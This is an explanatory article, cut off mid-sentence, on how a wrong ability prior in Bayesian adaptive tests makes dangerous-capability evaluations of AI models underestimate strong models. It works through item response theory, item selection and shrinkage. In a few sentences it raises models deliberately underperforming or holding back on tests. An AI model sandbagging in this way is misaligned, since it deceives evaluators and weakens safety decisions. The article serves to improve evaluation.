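# Misspecified ability priors in adaptive tests of AI capabilities

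## Adaptive tests and the role of the prior

In an adaptive test, the answers so far determine the next question. A correct answer leads to a harder question and a wrong answer to an easier one, so few questions are wasted on what the tester already knows about the test-taker's ability. In the Bayesian version, the tester starts with a guess about that ability, called the prior, and revises it after every answer. Testing bodies have examined people this way for decades, and researchers now do the same with AI models because long tests have become expensive.

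If the prior does not fit the models under test, the tester may ask unhelpful questions, report a score that is too low or too high, and stop before the answers have corrected either one. These errors matter most when a developer uses the test to find out whether a model is dangerous. Researchers have worked out much of the problem by algebra and simulation, but they have measured less of it on real AI models and very little on tests of dangerous capabilities.

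### Dangerous-capability evaluations

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) divides the safety testing of powerful models into two kinds of evaluation. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could contribute to extreme harm, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone build a weapon. An alignment evaluation tests whether the model is inclined to use such abilities to cause harm. The paper's rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned. Under this rule, good behaviour does not make up for a dangerous capability that the tester missed.

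The earlier tests surveyed in *FUSE* (2026) range from question sets on hazardous knowledge to realistic tasks that an AI agent carries out on its own. A test score is only part of what such an evaluation needs. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the evaluation has to show what a model adds to a credible threat beyond the tools an attacker already has.

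Developers tie decisions to test results. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies with published safety policies in December 2025. Nine of the policies set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer has said it needs stronger safeguards. Nine contain conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development.

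On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. It paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that further testing had shown by 1 September that the model met the threshold, and that the company had delayed parts of its development and release. OpenAI released the model two days later with strengthened protections (*Safety overview*, 2026). The threshold is described in prose, without a numerical cutoff, and OpenAI combined automated benchmarks with expert judgement, so test scores informed the decision but did not determine it. Still, scores that were too low in early August would have weakened the case for the pause. *Expanding External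 Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of error a false negative, in which evaluators do not detect a dangerous capability that exists.

Evaluators also have limited time and money. Charnock and colleagues note that outside evaluators typically get days with a new model when they might want weeks; two such evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, estimate that a full pass through modern safety benchmarks takes around 100,000 responses. Agent tasks need fewer responses, but each one is expensive. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one public agent leaderboard cost about $40,000 for nine models, and that a single run through one agent benchmark cost up to $2,829.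 The UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* found that the model solved around 8% of the institute's hacking tasks only when it could use more than 10 million tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write) on a single task.

Adaptive tests are appealing because they can ask fewer questions. Truong, Goodman and colleagues (2026) report in *A Measurement Science Roadmap* that about 31 adaptively chosen questions out of 4,985 were enough for a reliable estimate on one AI safety benchmark. Savings this large are limited to question-and-answer tests. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* gives a reduction of 2 to 3.5 times for agent tasks, compared with 100 to 200 times for static benchmarks. However, the agent figure comes from a fixed filter that keeps tasks of medium difficulty, not from an adaptive test.

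### Item response theory

To compare test-takers who have answered different questions, the tester needs a model of how ability and questions together produce answers. Item response theory supplies one. It treats every question or task, called an item, as having a place on the same line as the test-takers. The ability of a test-taker is a number θ on that line. In the two-parameter version, the chance that the test-taker passes an item is

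P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the item's difficulty, the ability at which a test-taker passes half the time, and a is its discrimination, which governs how sharply the chance of passing rises around that point.

An easy item might have difficulty −1 and discrimination 1, and a hard item difficulty 2 and discrimination 2. For each, the probability of passing follows an S-shaped curve from near 0 to near 1 as ability increases. The easy item's curve rises gradually, mostly at lower abilities, while the hard item's curve stays nearly flat until ability passes 1 and then rises steeply. A model of ability 0 passes the easy item 73% of the time and the hard one 2% of the time. These figures are 95% and 50% for a model of ability 2, and 98% and 88% for a model of ability 3. The hard item is better for telling the last two models apart, since both nearly always pass the easy one.

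Multiple-choice questions complicate matters, because a model that knows nothing still gets some of them right. The three-parameter version, which Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, set out in their case for testing AI systems as psychologists test people, adds a guessing parameter c:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Give the hard item four answer options, so that c is about 0.25, and the model of ability 0 passes it 26% of the time instead of 2%. A pass on a hard item is then much weaker evidence of high ability. (The chance of passing at θ = b also rises, from a half to 62.5%, so "difficulty" no longer marks the halfway point.)

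Whether AI testers need the guessing parameter depends on the test. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted these curves to the answers of up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Adding the guessing parameter improved the fit on one benchmark by one standard criterion, and on none by a stricter one. But those benchmarks score written responses, which leave little room for lucky guesses. Spagliardi and colleagues used the two-parameter curve even for WMDP (Bio), a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge relevant to bioweapons, where guessing could well matter. They also count a wrong answer on that test as the safe response, so a high θ means little hazardous knowledge. A capability test needs the opposite scale.

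The ability scale has no natural zero or unit, because the formula depends only on the gap between θ and b, multiplied by a. Adding 5 to every ability and difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all and halving every discrimination. Researchers therefore have to choose a zero and a unit, and they usually do so by giving the calibration models, the AI models whose answers were used to estimate the item parameters, an average ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An ability of 1.6 then means 1.6 standard deviations above the average of that group, as Zhuang and colleagues explain.

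### The adaptive loop

An adaptive session starts with a prior on the test-taker's ability and a bank of items whose difficulty and discrimination have already been estimated. The tester picks the item expected to be most informative at the current ability estimate, records a pass or a fail, updates the estimate, and repeats until a stopping rule is met.

Adaptive tests usually choose the most informative item by Fisher information, which measures how precisely an item estimates ability at a given point on the scale. Under the two-parameter model, Fisher information is greatest when the item's difficulty equals that ability, and it grows with the square of the item's discrimination. Some testers instead use expected information gain, which averages over all the abilities they still consider possible.

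The tester updates the prior after each answer using Bayes' rule. For every possible ability, the tester multiplies the prior probability by the probability that a test-taker of that ability would have given the observed answer, then rescales the results to sum to one. The result is the posterior, which serves as the prior for the next answer. The tester reports either the peak or the mean of the posterior as a single score.

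Suppose the prior is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and every item in the bank has discrimination 2. The most informative first item has difficulty 0. The model passes it, and the peak of the posterior moves from 0 to 0.52. The tester then chooses an item of difficulty 0.5. A second pass would move the peak to 0.90, and a fail would move it back to 0.16. With only two answers, the prior still strongly affects all of these estimates.

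Software for testing AI models runs the same loop. Spagliardi and colleagues' algorithm starts with an ability estimate of 0, selects items by Fisher information, uses the peak of the posterior as the score, and stops after a fixed number of items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues likewise use the peak of the posterior under a standard normal prior. Adaptive tests for humans commonly stop instead when the standard deviation of the posterior falls below a chosen value, so some people get longer tests than others.

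The answers in an adaptive test can outweigh the prior within about 20 items. In *Adaptive EAP Estimation of Ability in a Microcomputer Environment*, Bock and Mislevy used a standard normal prior and simulated a person of ability −0.5 answering items modelled on a US military vocabulary test. After 20 items, the posterior had a standard deviation of about 0.25 and nearly matched the curve implied by the answers alone. In a further 500 simulated sessions, the standard deviation fell to 0.3 within 24 items in half the sessions, and the longest session took 38. These results are encouraging, but the conditions were favourable, because the simulated person's ability was half a standard deviation from the centre of the prior and the items were always well suited to the current estimate.

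Bayesian adaptive testing goes back to Roger Owen's *A Bayesian Approach to Tailored Testing* (1969), which put a normal prior on the examinee's ability, derived formulas for the posterior mean and variance, and used them to choose items one at a time, with an allowance for guessing. A journal version, *A Bayesian Sequential Procedure for Quantal Response*, followed in 1975. To simplify the arithmetic, Owen treated the posterior after each answer as normal. Bock and Mislevy called that a "patently false assumption" and pointed out that the order of the items affects the score under Owen's procedure. They computed the posterior numerically instead.

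By then cheap computers were making such tests practical. Truong and colleagues report that the GRE, the GMAT and many American state assessments have since used adaptive testing. They also cite a reading test that was as reliable with 75 adaptively chosen items as with 125 random ones.

### When the prior does not fit

Sloman, Cavagnaro and Broomell (2023), in *Knowing what to know*, studied the same loop in psychology experiments, where a computer picks each stimulus to learn as much as possible about a participant. They distinguish the specified prior, which is the distribution of the trait that the experimenter assumes before the first answer, from the population distribution, which is how the trait is actually spread among the participants. They call a gap between the two "prior misinformation", also known as prior misspecification. The tester's estimate of how much an item will reveal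 is guaranteed to be correct on average over many test-takers only when the two distributions match.

A misspecified prior can do more harm in an adaptive test than in a fixed one. It can distort how the tester interprets the answers in either case, but in an adaptive test it also influences which answers the tester sees.

A prior is misspecified when it does not match the distribution of ability in the whole group that the tester is going to examine. A single surprising test-taker does not make it misspecified, because even a correct prior gives some probability to extreme abilities. For AI models, it is not obvious what the group is. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities mostly test the newest and strongest language models shortly before release, rather than a random sample of all language models.

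A tester who uses the standard normal prior assumes that the next model comes from a group much like the calibration models, whose average ability is set to zero. Under this prior, the next model has about a 2.3% chance of having an ability above 2 and about a one in 740 chance of having one above 3. That assumption is reasonable for another model from the same pool, largely by construction. But for a new frontier model tested on items calibrated with last year's models, it implies a 50% chance that the new model is below last year's average. Few evaluators would state that assumption explicitly, but they make it when they accept the default prior.

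The effect of a wrong response model on the final score can look much like that of a wrong prior. The tester may have left out guessing where AI models do guess, or assumed one ability where there are several; Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed three abilities to account for their eight benchmarks. Most items in an adaptive test go unasked, and according to *Bayesian model-averaging stochastic item selection for adaptive testing* (2025), ignoring the missing answers introduces bias when the response model is misspecified.

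The other problem is wrong item parameters, a constant worry with AI models because there are so few to calibrate on. If every calibration model fails an item, the estimate of its difficulty tends towards infinity. Discrimination estimates are also unstable. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted one benchmark separately on two halves of their models, the 25 items with the highest estimated discrimination in the first half kept only 28% of it in the second. Adding priors on the item parameters, which are separate from the prior on ability, raised this to 68%.

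A longer test reduces the influence of a wrong prior, as long as the bank contains items near the model's true ability. It does not correct a wrong item response curve or wrong item parameters, and may only make the tester more confident in a biased score. It also does not help when a model underperforms on purpose or runs out of tokens before it can finish a task.

A wrong prior can affect the choice of items, the score, the stopping point and the decision. Suppose a new model has a true ability of 3, and the tester starts from a standard normal prior with items of discrimination 2. The first item has difficulty 0. The tester expects a 50% chance of a pass, but the real chance is 99.8%, so the answer does almost nothing to distinguish this model from a merely good one. Shrinkage, the pull of a Bayesian estimate towards the mean of the prior, then lowers the score. If the test stops early,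 because the item budget is small or because the posterior has narrowed around too low a value, the model doesn't receive the later items that would have corrected the score. Whether any of this affects the decision depends on the capability threshold. An estimate of 2.5 for this model does no harm if the threshold is 1, but if the threshold is 2.8, the tester misses a dangerous capability.

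## How a wrong prior changes the choice of items

The harm from a badly matched first item depends on how the tester ranks the items, how quickly the answers correct the tester's beliefs, and whether the tester is unsure about anything besides ability.

### Expected information gain

An item is worth asking when the tester cannot predict the answer, and when the reason is that the tester does not know the ability. Expected information gain (EIG) puts a number on this:

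EIG = H(Y) − average over θ of H(Y | θ)

Here Y is the answer and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For an answer that is a pass with probability p,

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

which is 1 bit for a coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. H(Y) is the tester's present uncertainty about the answer. The average subtracted from it is the uncertainty that would remain if the tester knew the ability exactly. The difference is called the mutual information between ability and answer. It also equals the expected fall in the entropy of the ability distribution, which is how Gautheron, Jacoby and Harrison (2026), in *Active Inference with People*, define it.

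With a standard normal prior and an item of difficulty 0 and discrimination 2, the tester predicts a pass with probability 50%, so H(Y) is 1 bit. The entropy at a given ability depends on the chance of a pass there. At ability 0 the chance is 50% and the entropy is 1 bit. At ability 1 the chance is 88% and the entropy is 0.53 bits, and at ability 2 the entropy is 0.13 bits. The entropies are the same at the corresponding negative abilities. Their average, weighted by the prior, is 0.667 bits, so the expected gain is 1 − 0.667 = 0.333 bits.

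The same calculation for two more items gives these results. The last column is the Fisher information, a²P(1 − P), at the tester's starting estimate of 0.

| Item | Predicted chance of a pass | Entropy of the predicted answer | Average entropy given ability | Expected information gain | Fisher information at ability 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0, a = 2 | 50% | 1.000 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 1.00 |
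| b = 0, a = 1 | 50% | 1.000 | 0.865 | 0.135 | 0.25 |
| b = 1.5, a = 2 | 13% | 0.556 | 0.374 | 0.182 | 0.18 |

Both rules choose the item with difficulty b = 0 and discrimination a = 2, but they rank different items second. Fisher information is calculated only at ability 0, where a model fails the item of difficulty 1.5 about 95% of the time. Expected information gain also includes the chance that the ability is 1 or 2, where that item separates models well.

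The two rules differ mainly in their choice of the first few items, when the prior also has the most influence. Once the posterior is narrow, an item's expected gain is roughly proportional to its Fisher information multiplied by the posterior variance, so the two rules rank items in the same order. *Bayesian model-averaging stochastic item selection for adaptive testing* criticizes the Fisher rule for evaluating items at a point estimate that is still poor early in the test.

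The choice of rule seems to matter little in practice. The same paper simulated people with abilities from −3 to 3 answering several psychological questionnaires, and on most of them a Fisher rule and an entropy rule were almost equally accurate. On a set of work-disability scales, however, the Fisher rule could move the estimate further from the full-bank result at intermediate test lengths.

Switching to expected information gain does not protect against a wrong prior either, because it averages over abilities using weights from the prior. A standard normal prior gives abilities above 3 almost no weight, so an item that is useful only at those abilities has an expected information gain close to zero.

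Both rules also choose one item at a time, without planning later ones. Li, Gibbons and Ročková (2026), in *Deep Computerized Adaptive Testing*, trained a neural network to plan the whole sequence. On a 57-item test of cognitive ability, it needed 11.2 items on average to reach a set precision, against 12.6 for the mutual-information rule. The network learned from simulated test sessions, though, so the choices of such a planner depend on the spread of ability among its simulated test-takers. If that spread does not match the models under test, planning ahead could make the mismatch affect the choice of items more.

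### What a badly matched item costs

P(1 − P), where P is the probability of passing an item, reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the item's difficulty equals the test-taker's ability. A model of ability 3 passes an item of difficulty 0 and discrimination 1 about 95% of the time, and the item carries about 18% of the Fisher information of a well-matched item with the same discrimination. If both items have discrimination 2, the share falls to about 1%.

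High discrimination makes a mismatch worse because the item's curve has flattened out by ability 3. The ranking of the three items in the table reverses at that ability. The item with difficulty 1.5 has a Fisher information of 0.18, the item with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1 has 0.05, and the tester's first choice has 0.01.

The answer to the first item still gives some information about ability. A pass multiplies the prior density at ability 3 by 1.995 and lowers the density at every negative ability. But it multiplies the density at ability 2 by 1.964, so it barely helps to distinguish ability 2 from ability 3.

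Suppose every item has discrimination 2, the tester always picks an item whose difficulty equals the current peak of the posterior, and the model keeps passing. The first six items then have difficulties 0, 0.52, 0.91, 1.23, 1.52 and 1.77, and the seventh has difficulty 2.0. A model of ability 3 has about an 83% chance of passing the first six, which together provide about 68% as much Fisher information about its ability as one item of difficulty 3.

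This tester wastes roughly five items because of the wrong prior. That hardly matters in a test of 100 items, but in a test of ten, the tester uses more than half of the items to find the right region of the scale. Agent evaluations are often closer to the ten-item test, because each task is expensive.

A wider prior doesn't change the first item, but it makes the tester raise the difficulty faster after an unexpected run of passes. After three passes in a row, the posterior peaks at 1.2 under a standard normal prior, and at 2.3 if the prior's standard deviation is 2 instead of 1.

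### The two roles of the prior

Sloman and colleagues analyse the prior's role in scoring separately from its role in choosing items. In scoring, later answers can correct the prior, so a deliberately vague one is a reasonable way to express ignorance. In choosing items, the prior is a forecast of how often each ability will occur, and the tester acts on it immediately. Using a vague prior here means assuming that very weak and very strong models are both common. If that assumption is false, the item with the highest expected gain under the prior may not be the most informative one across the models actually tested.

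To measure the gap between forecast and reality, Sloman and colleagues define the expected focal divergence. Write p₁ for probabilities under the specified prior and p₀ for probabilities in the actual population. For each possible answer y, the tester's beliefs move from p₁(θ) to p₁(θ | y). The size of that move is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The expected information gain averages these moves using the answers the tester predicts:

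EIG = Σ p₁(y) × KL( p₁(θ | y) ‖ p₁(θ) )

The expected focal divergence averages the same moves over the answers the population really gives:

U¹ = Σ p₀(y) × KL( p₁(θ | y) ‖ p₁(θ) )

The two are equal when the specified prior matches the population distribution.

The expected focal divergence is the sum of three terms:

U¹ = H(Y₀) + KL( Y₀ ‖ Y₁ ) + Σ p₀(y) ∫ p₁(θ | y) log p(y | θ) dθ

H(Y₀) is the *response variability*, the entropy of the answers the population actually gives. The next term is the *surprisal*, the distance between those answers and the ones the tester predicted. The last term is the *hindsight*, which measures how well the tester's updated beliefs account for the answer just seen. It is at most zero, and values closer to zero are better.

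For the item with b = 0 and a = 2, different combinations of response variability, surprisal and hindsight can produce the same total. If the population is standard normal, as the tester assumes, response variability is 1 bit, surprisal is 0 and hindsight is −0.667, for a total of 0.333. If instead every model has ability 3, nearly all of them pass, so response variability falls to 0.025 bits. Surprisal rises to 0.975 bits because the tester expected only half of them to pass. Hindsight is unchanged, so the total is again 0.333.

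By symmetry, a pass and a fail on this item shift the standard normal prior equally far in opposite directions, so the tester's forecast of movement is correct even though the prior is badly wrong. But if the population consists entirely of such models, the tester cannot use the item to distinguish one model from another, and most of the movement just corrects the error in the prior.

The divergence between the prior and the posterior measures only how far the beliefs moved, so a large divergence does not show that they moved towards the truth. A lucky guess by a weak model can move them as far as a deserved pass by a strong one.

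When test-takers can guess, a prior that is too low affects the test differently from one that is too high. Sloman and colleagues worked through a multiple-choice example with a standard normal prior, in which even the weakest test-taker answers 20% of items correctly. When they centred the population on 2, the item chosen by the adaptive rule moved the posterior much less than forecast. When they centred it on −2, the item moved the posterior much more than forecast, because the answers were both more variable and more surprising. In their simulations, these larger updates did not help the test find the true ability any faster, since much of the extra variability was due to guessing.

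### Simulated tests with a wrong prior

The same paper provides the strongest evidence against worrying about a wrong prior. Sloman and colleagues simulated test-takers who answered according to the three-parameter curve, with a guessing parameter of 0.2 and a discrimination of 2.72. The items had 31 difficulty levels, spaced evenly from −3 to 3. In the fixed design, each simulated test-taker answered one item at each level, in random order. In the adaptive design, the computer chose 31 items by expected information gain and could repeat a level any number of times. Each condition had 1,000 runs, each with a new true ability drawn from the population. The outcome was the log of the tester's final posterior probability for the true ability.

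They varied the mismatch between prior and population in three ways:

| What varied | Population | Specified prior |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Mean −2, 0 or 2; SD 1 | Mean 0, SD 1 |
| Prior, with the population off-centre | Mean 2, SD 1 | Mean 2, SD 1; mean 0, SD 1; or mean 0, SD 2 |
| Width of the prior only | Mean 0, SD 1 | Mean 0; SD 1, 0.65 or 2 |

The adaptive design beat the fixed design in every comparison. By the end of the test, adaptive choice with a wrong prior had overtaken the fixed design with the correct prior. Wide priors generally recovered faster than narrow wrong ones. This held even in the last set of runs, where the prior with standard deviation 2 started at a disadvantage because it gave the true ability less probability than the narrow prior did.

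These results contradict the simple argument that a wrong prior leads to bad items, and that bad items make an adaptive test worse than an ordinary one. The bad items come early and the test corrects itself. There is also a mathematical reason to expect this, set out by Sloman, Bharti and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Active Learning in the Presence of Nuisance Parameters*. If ability alone fixes the chance of every answer, the average change in the log-probability of the true ability is

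KL( answers at the true ability ‖ answers the tester predicts )

and a divergence cannot be negative. Answers may mislead the tester in a single session, but on average they favour the truth under any prior that does not rule it out.

The comparison also favors adaptive testing more than it may seem to, because most of the fixed test's items were far from any one test-taker's ability. Ignoring guessing, seven or eight well-matched items of this discrimination provide as much Fisher information as all 31 evenly spread ones. An adaptive test could therefore choose half of its items poorly and still outperform the fixed test. Its advantage would be smaller over a fixed test built for strong models, with mostly hard items.

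Several other conditions of the simulation rarely hold for AI models:

- The computer knew the exact difficulty and discrimination of every item.
- There were items at every level of the tested range, and the hardest was one standard deviation above the centre of the strongest population. Many banks for AI models run out of hard items well before that.
- A single ability determined the answers.
- Every item was steep, so a handful of well-placed ones was enough to pin the ability down.
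- The test had 31 items. Sloman and colleagues themselves point out that with far fewer responses, the head start from a correct prior leads to a more accurate final result.

The outcome measure averages over a whole population, but an evaluator of dangerous capabilities cares most about the few strongest models. The average can improve while the estimates for those models remain too low.

The prior mattered more in another of the paper's simulations, on memory. The task was to estimate how quickly a person forgets by choosing how many seconds to wait before testing recall. The chance of recall after x seconds was a(x + 1)^(−b), where a is the initial accuracy and b the rate of forgetting. The fixed design used ten delays, ten times each, and the adaptive design could choose any whole number of seconds up to 100. The adaptive design again did better under every type of prior when both designs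 used the same one. But after 100 trials, the fixed design with the correct prior generally did better than the adaptive design with a prior for slow forgetters applied to fast ones.

The memory task also shows that a prior can be "uninformative" in two different ways. A prior that spread belief evenly over a and b did nearly as well as the correct one, but a prior designed to make the predicted answers as varied as possible did much worse. For a capability test, this favours a prior that is broad on the ability scale over one tuned to make the predicted pass rates as varied as possible.

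### When the tester must choose between explanations

Adaptive choice worsened the effect of a misleading prior when Sloman and colleagues tested which of two formulas a person's memory followed, rather than estimating the person's rate of forgetting. The formulas were the power law above and an exponential curve, a·exp(−bx). They gave the two formulas equal prior probability, which was correct, and varied only the priors on a and b within each formula. They ran 1,600 simulated experiments, covering every combination of two priors, two populations, two true formulas and two designs.

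With the correct prior, the adaptive design identified the right formula faster than the fixed design did. With the wrong prior, the evidence initially favoured the wrong formula, and the adaptive design pushed the tester further towards it. In one condition, the evidence still misled the tester after 80 trials, more than many real experiments run.

The difference arises because the prior affects what some hypotheses predict. In an ability test, "this model has ability 2" predicts the same pass rates under any prior. But "this person's memory follows the power law" predicts nothing until the tester says which values of a and b are likely. If those values are wrong, the hypothesis makes wrong predictions even when it is true.

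The adaptive rule then picks the delays where the two sets of predictions differ most, which may produce strong evidence for the wrong formula. A fixed schedule includes some trials at delays that seem uninformative, and these can correct a and b before the tester reaches a firm conclusion.

According to Sloman and colleagues, this danger arises whenever knowing the quantity of interest is not enough to predict the answers, because other unknowns also affect them. Statisticians call these unknowns nuisance parameters. Many capability tests have them, though a test of one ability does not if the properties of its items are known and the model performs at its best.

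A tester may fail to draw out a model's full ability. Suppose, for example, that a poor software setup lowers a model's performance on every task by the equivalent of 1.5 points of ability. A model of ability 3 then answers like a model of ability 1.5. An adaptive test chooses items based on those answers and converges efficiently on an estimate of 1.5. If the tester assumes that nothing was lost, more items under the same setup will never reveal the error, because the answers depend only on ability minus the loss. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, a model solved some hacking tasks only with a very large token budget, which suggests that such losses can be large.

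Tests that draw on several abilities raise the same problem. An agent may fail a task about pathogens because it doesn't know the biology or because it can't use the laboratory software. A tester who wants to measure biology knowledge but has the wrong prior about software skill will attribute some failures to the wrong cause.

In AI testing, the closest parallel to choosing between formulas is deciding whether a model scored badly because it is weak or because it is holding back. Testers have to assume what the answers would look like under each explanation, and they have little experience to base those assumptions on. If those assumptions are wrong, items chosen to separate the two explanations could appear to give strong evidence for the wrong one. This is an inference from the memory simulations, which did not involve AI models.

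Sloman, Bharti and colleagues show that a learner with a wrong prior can be worse off with data than without it. In their simplest example, an outcome is the sum of two influences, and the learner wants to measure only one of them. If the other influence is larger than the learner expects, the learner attributes the excess to the one being measured. The posterior can then move away from the truth on average.

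They also proved that the harm has no limit under conditions that this example meets. For any finite number of trials, some distribution of the unwanted influence is misleading enough that the trials cannot undo the harm. Learning about the unwanted influence reduces the danger, but it takes trials away from learning about the quantity of interest. For an AI evaluator, that could mean repeating some tasks with a different setup or a larger token budget instead of moving on to new ones.

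### When the response curve is wrong

If the response curve is wrong, collecting more answers does not fix the error, because no value of θ describes the AI model's behaviour correctly. Sloman and colleagues cite earlier work in which estimates under a misspecified statistical model kept moving away from the best available value, until random question selection gave better results than adaptive selection.

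Most of the later theory concerns this case. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Barlas, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) simulates a search for two hidden objects that emit a signal, in which a computer chooses where to measure next by expected information gain. When its assumptions were correct, the computer measured around both objects and found them. When some measurements were corrupted and it did not allow for this, it could not tell which areas needed more exploration and failed to locate both objects. Wrong answer keys in an AI benchmark, or an automatic grader that sometimes misjudges solutions, would corrupt the data in a comparable way.

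Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, study how well a model fitted to actively chosen data predicts outcomes elsewhere. They split the squared prediction error into three parts. The first is the error that remains even with the best possible version of the wrong model. The second is the error from fitting that model to limited data. The third is an interaction between the two, which is positive when both errors point the same way and negative when they partly cancel. The chosen data affect the last two parts, but a rule that maximises expected information gain ignores whether the data are representative and whether the errors will cancel.

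The result concerns prediction rather than ability scores, but it matters for adaptive testing because an evaluator usually wants to know how a model would do on a wide range of harmful tasks. The items that estimate θ most precisely may be unrepresentative of those tasks. This does no harm if the response curve is right, because θ then predicts performance on the rest, but if the curve is wrong, performance on the chosen items may predict performance on the others poorly.

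Researchers disagree about the right general approach. Barlas and colleagues replace the usual probability of an answer with a loss function that gives less weight to suspect data, both when choosing measurements and when drawing conclusions. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) calls earlier methods of this kind ad hoc and treats the problem as choosing the design that does best in the worst case.

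*Optimal experimental design* (2024), a review of the field, describes a method in which the experimenter uses one model to draw conclusions and another to forecast the data when choosing what to measure. An AI tester could similarly score with a conventional prior and choose items with a prior that puts more weight on high ability. But the review calls such methods a partial solution at best, because they depend on the experimenter being able to specify a better model.

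Worst-case methods have a similar difficulty, because the experimenter must specify how far the truth might be from the assumptions. According to the review, there is no settled way to decide this. For a new AI model, the experimenter would have to choose in advance whether to guard against an ability one or three standard deviations above the calibration models.

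## How a wrong prior pulls the score towards itself

A Bayesian score is a compromise between the answers and the prior, so a tester whose prior is too low will underrate a strong model even if every item is well matched to the model's ability. A short formula gives the approximate size of the error.

### Three ways to score the same answers

A maximum likelihood score ignores the prior. The tester reports the ability that makes the observed answers most probable. Under the two-parameter curve, this is the value θ̂ that solves

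Σ aⱼ (xⱼ − Pⱼ(θ̂)) = 0

where xⱼ is 1 if the model passed item j and 0 if it failed, and Pⱼ(θ̂) is the chance that a model of ability θ̂ passes that item. If every item has discrimination 1, the solution is the ability at which the average number of passes equals the number observed. A model that passes five out of ten items of difficulty 3 therefore scores exactly 3.

The posterior mode, the peak of the posterior, solves the same equation with one more term:

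(μ₀ − θ̂)/σ₀² + Σ aⱼ (xⱼ − Pⱼ(θ̂)) = 0

Here μ₀ is the prior's mean and σ₀ is its standard deviation. Spagliardi and colleagues score models this way in their adaptive safety test, with μ₀ = 0 and σ₀ = 1. The new term is the prior's pull on the estimate. It is negative when the estimate is above the prior mean, and its size grows with the distance between them. Doubling σ₀ cuts the term to a quarter.

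With a standard normal prior and discrimination 1, the equation implies that to score 3, a model must pass three more items than a model of ability 3 passes on average. On ten items of difficulty 3, a model of ability 3 passes five on average, so it needs eight passes to score 3. It passes eight or more about 5% of the time. If it passes five, its posterior mode is 2.1.

The third score, the posterior mean, is the average of all possible abilities, weighted by the posterior. The prior pulls on it too, because it comes from the same posterior as the mode. The two scores are equal when the posterior is symmetric. Bock and Mislevy preferred the mean because it is more stable over the first few items. Testers of AI models use both. *Leveraging computerized adaptive testing for cost-effective evaluation of large language models* reports the posterior mean for its medical test, again with a standard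 normal prior.

Maximum likelihood avoids the pull, but it gives no score to a model that has passed everything so far, because the likelihood keeps rising as θ increases. An adaptive test needs an estimate after the first answer, when every record is either all passes or all fails. *Prior Distribution and Entropy in Computer Adaptive Testing Ability Estimation* (Suárez-Cansino, López-Morales and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways around this that need no prior. The tester can add two imaginary items, one passed and one failed, but the estimate then tends to jump to an extreme value after the first real answer. Or the tester can move the estimate by a rule of thumb until the record contains both a pass and a fail, but in some circumstances this never settles on a value. A prior is neater because it gives a finite score to any set of answers.

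### The size of the pull

Suppose the true ability is θ and the score θ̂ lands fairly near it. Close to θ, the sum in the equation above is approximately

Σ aⱼ (xⱼ − Pⱼ(θ)) − I (θ̂ − θ)

where I is the total Fisher information of the items. The first part is luck. It averages zero, because Pⱼ(θ) is the model's real chance of passing item j, and this remains true when earlier answers decide which item comes next. Leaving it out gives

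(μ₀ − θ̂)/σ₀² = I (θ̂ − θ)

Solving for the average error, θ̂ − θ, gives

bias ≈ (μ₀ − θ) / (1 + σ₀² I)

The numerator is the distance from the true ability to the prior mean. The denominator compares the information in the answers with the information in the prior.

A well-matched item of discrimination 1 has a Fisher information of 0.25. For a model of ability 3 and a prior centred on 0, the formula gives:

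| Prior standard deviation | Well-matched items | Total Fisher information | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2.5 | −0.86 |
| 1 | 40 | 10 | −0.27 |
| 2 | 10 | 2.5 | −0.27 |
| 2 | 40 | 10 | −0.07 |

Doubling the prior's standard deviation reduces the bias as much as asking four times as many items. Steeper items reduce it too. Ten well-matched items of discrimination 2 have a total information of 10, so under the standard normal prior they also give a bias of −0.27.

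The formula is approximate, but it is close in this example. For ten items of difficulty 3, it predicts an average score of 2.14, and the exact posterior mode for five passes is 2.10.

Weak models get the opposite error. By the same calculation, a model of ability −3 scores about 0.86 too high after ten items. Suárez-Cansino and colleagues note that this regression towards the prior mean can favour weak examinees and harm able ones. The regression also narrows the gaps between models. After ten items, the scores of two models with abilities 2 and 3 differ by only 0.71 on average.

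### A model that passes every item

The table assumes that every item's difficulty matches the model's true ability. A real adaptive test matches each item to the current estimate, which starts at the prior mean and has to rise towards the true ability.

If the prior is standard normal, the items have discrimination 1 and the model keeps passing, its score (the posterior mode) rises to 0.40 after the first answer, then to 0.74, 1.04, 1.30 and 1.54. The steps shrink because the prior pulls harder as the score rises, and because the earlier passes count for less, since a model with the higher score would probably have passed those items anyway. Ten passes in a row bring the score to 2.54, and it takes 13 to bring it above 3.

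A model of ability 3 has about a 60% chance of passing the first five items. The tester then reports 1.54, about half the true value. (The posterior mean would be 1.58, so the choice between the two Bayesian scores hardly matters here.) The standard error doesn't warn the tester either. Spagliardi and colleagues calculate it as

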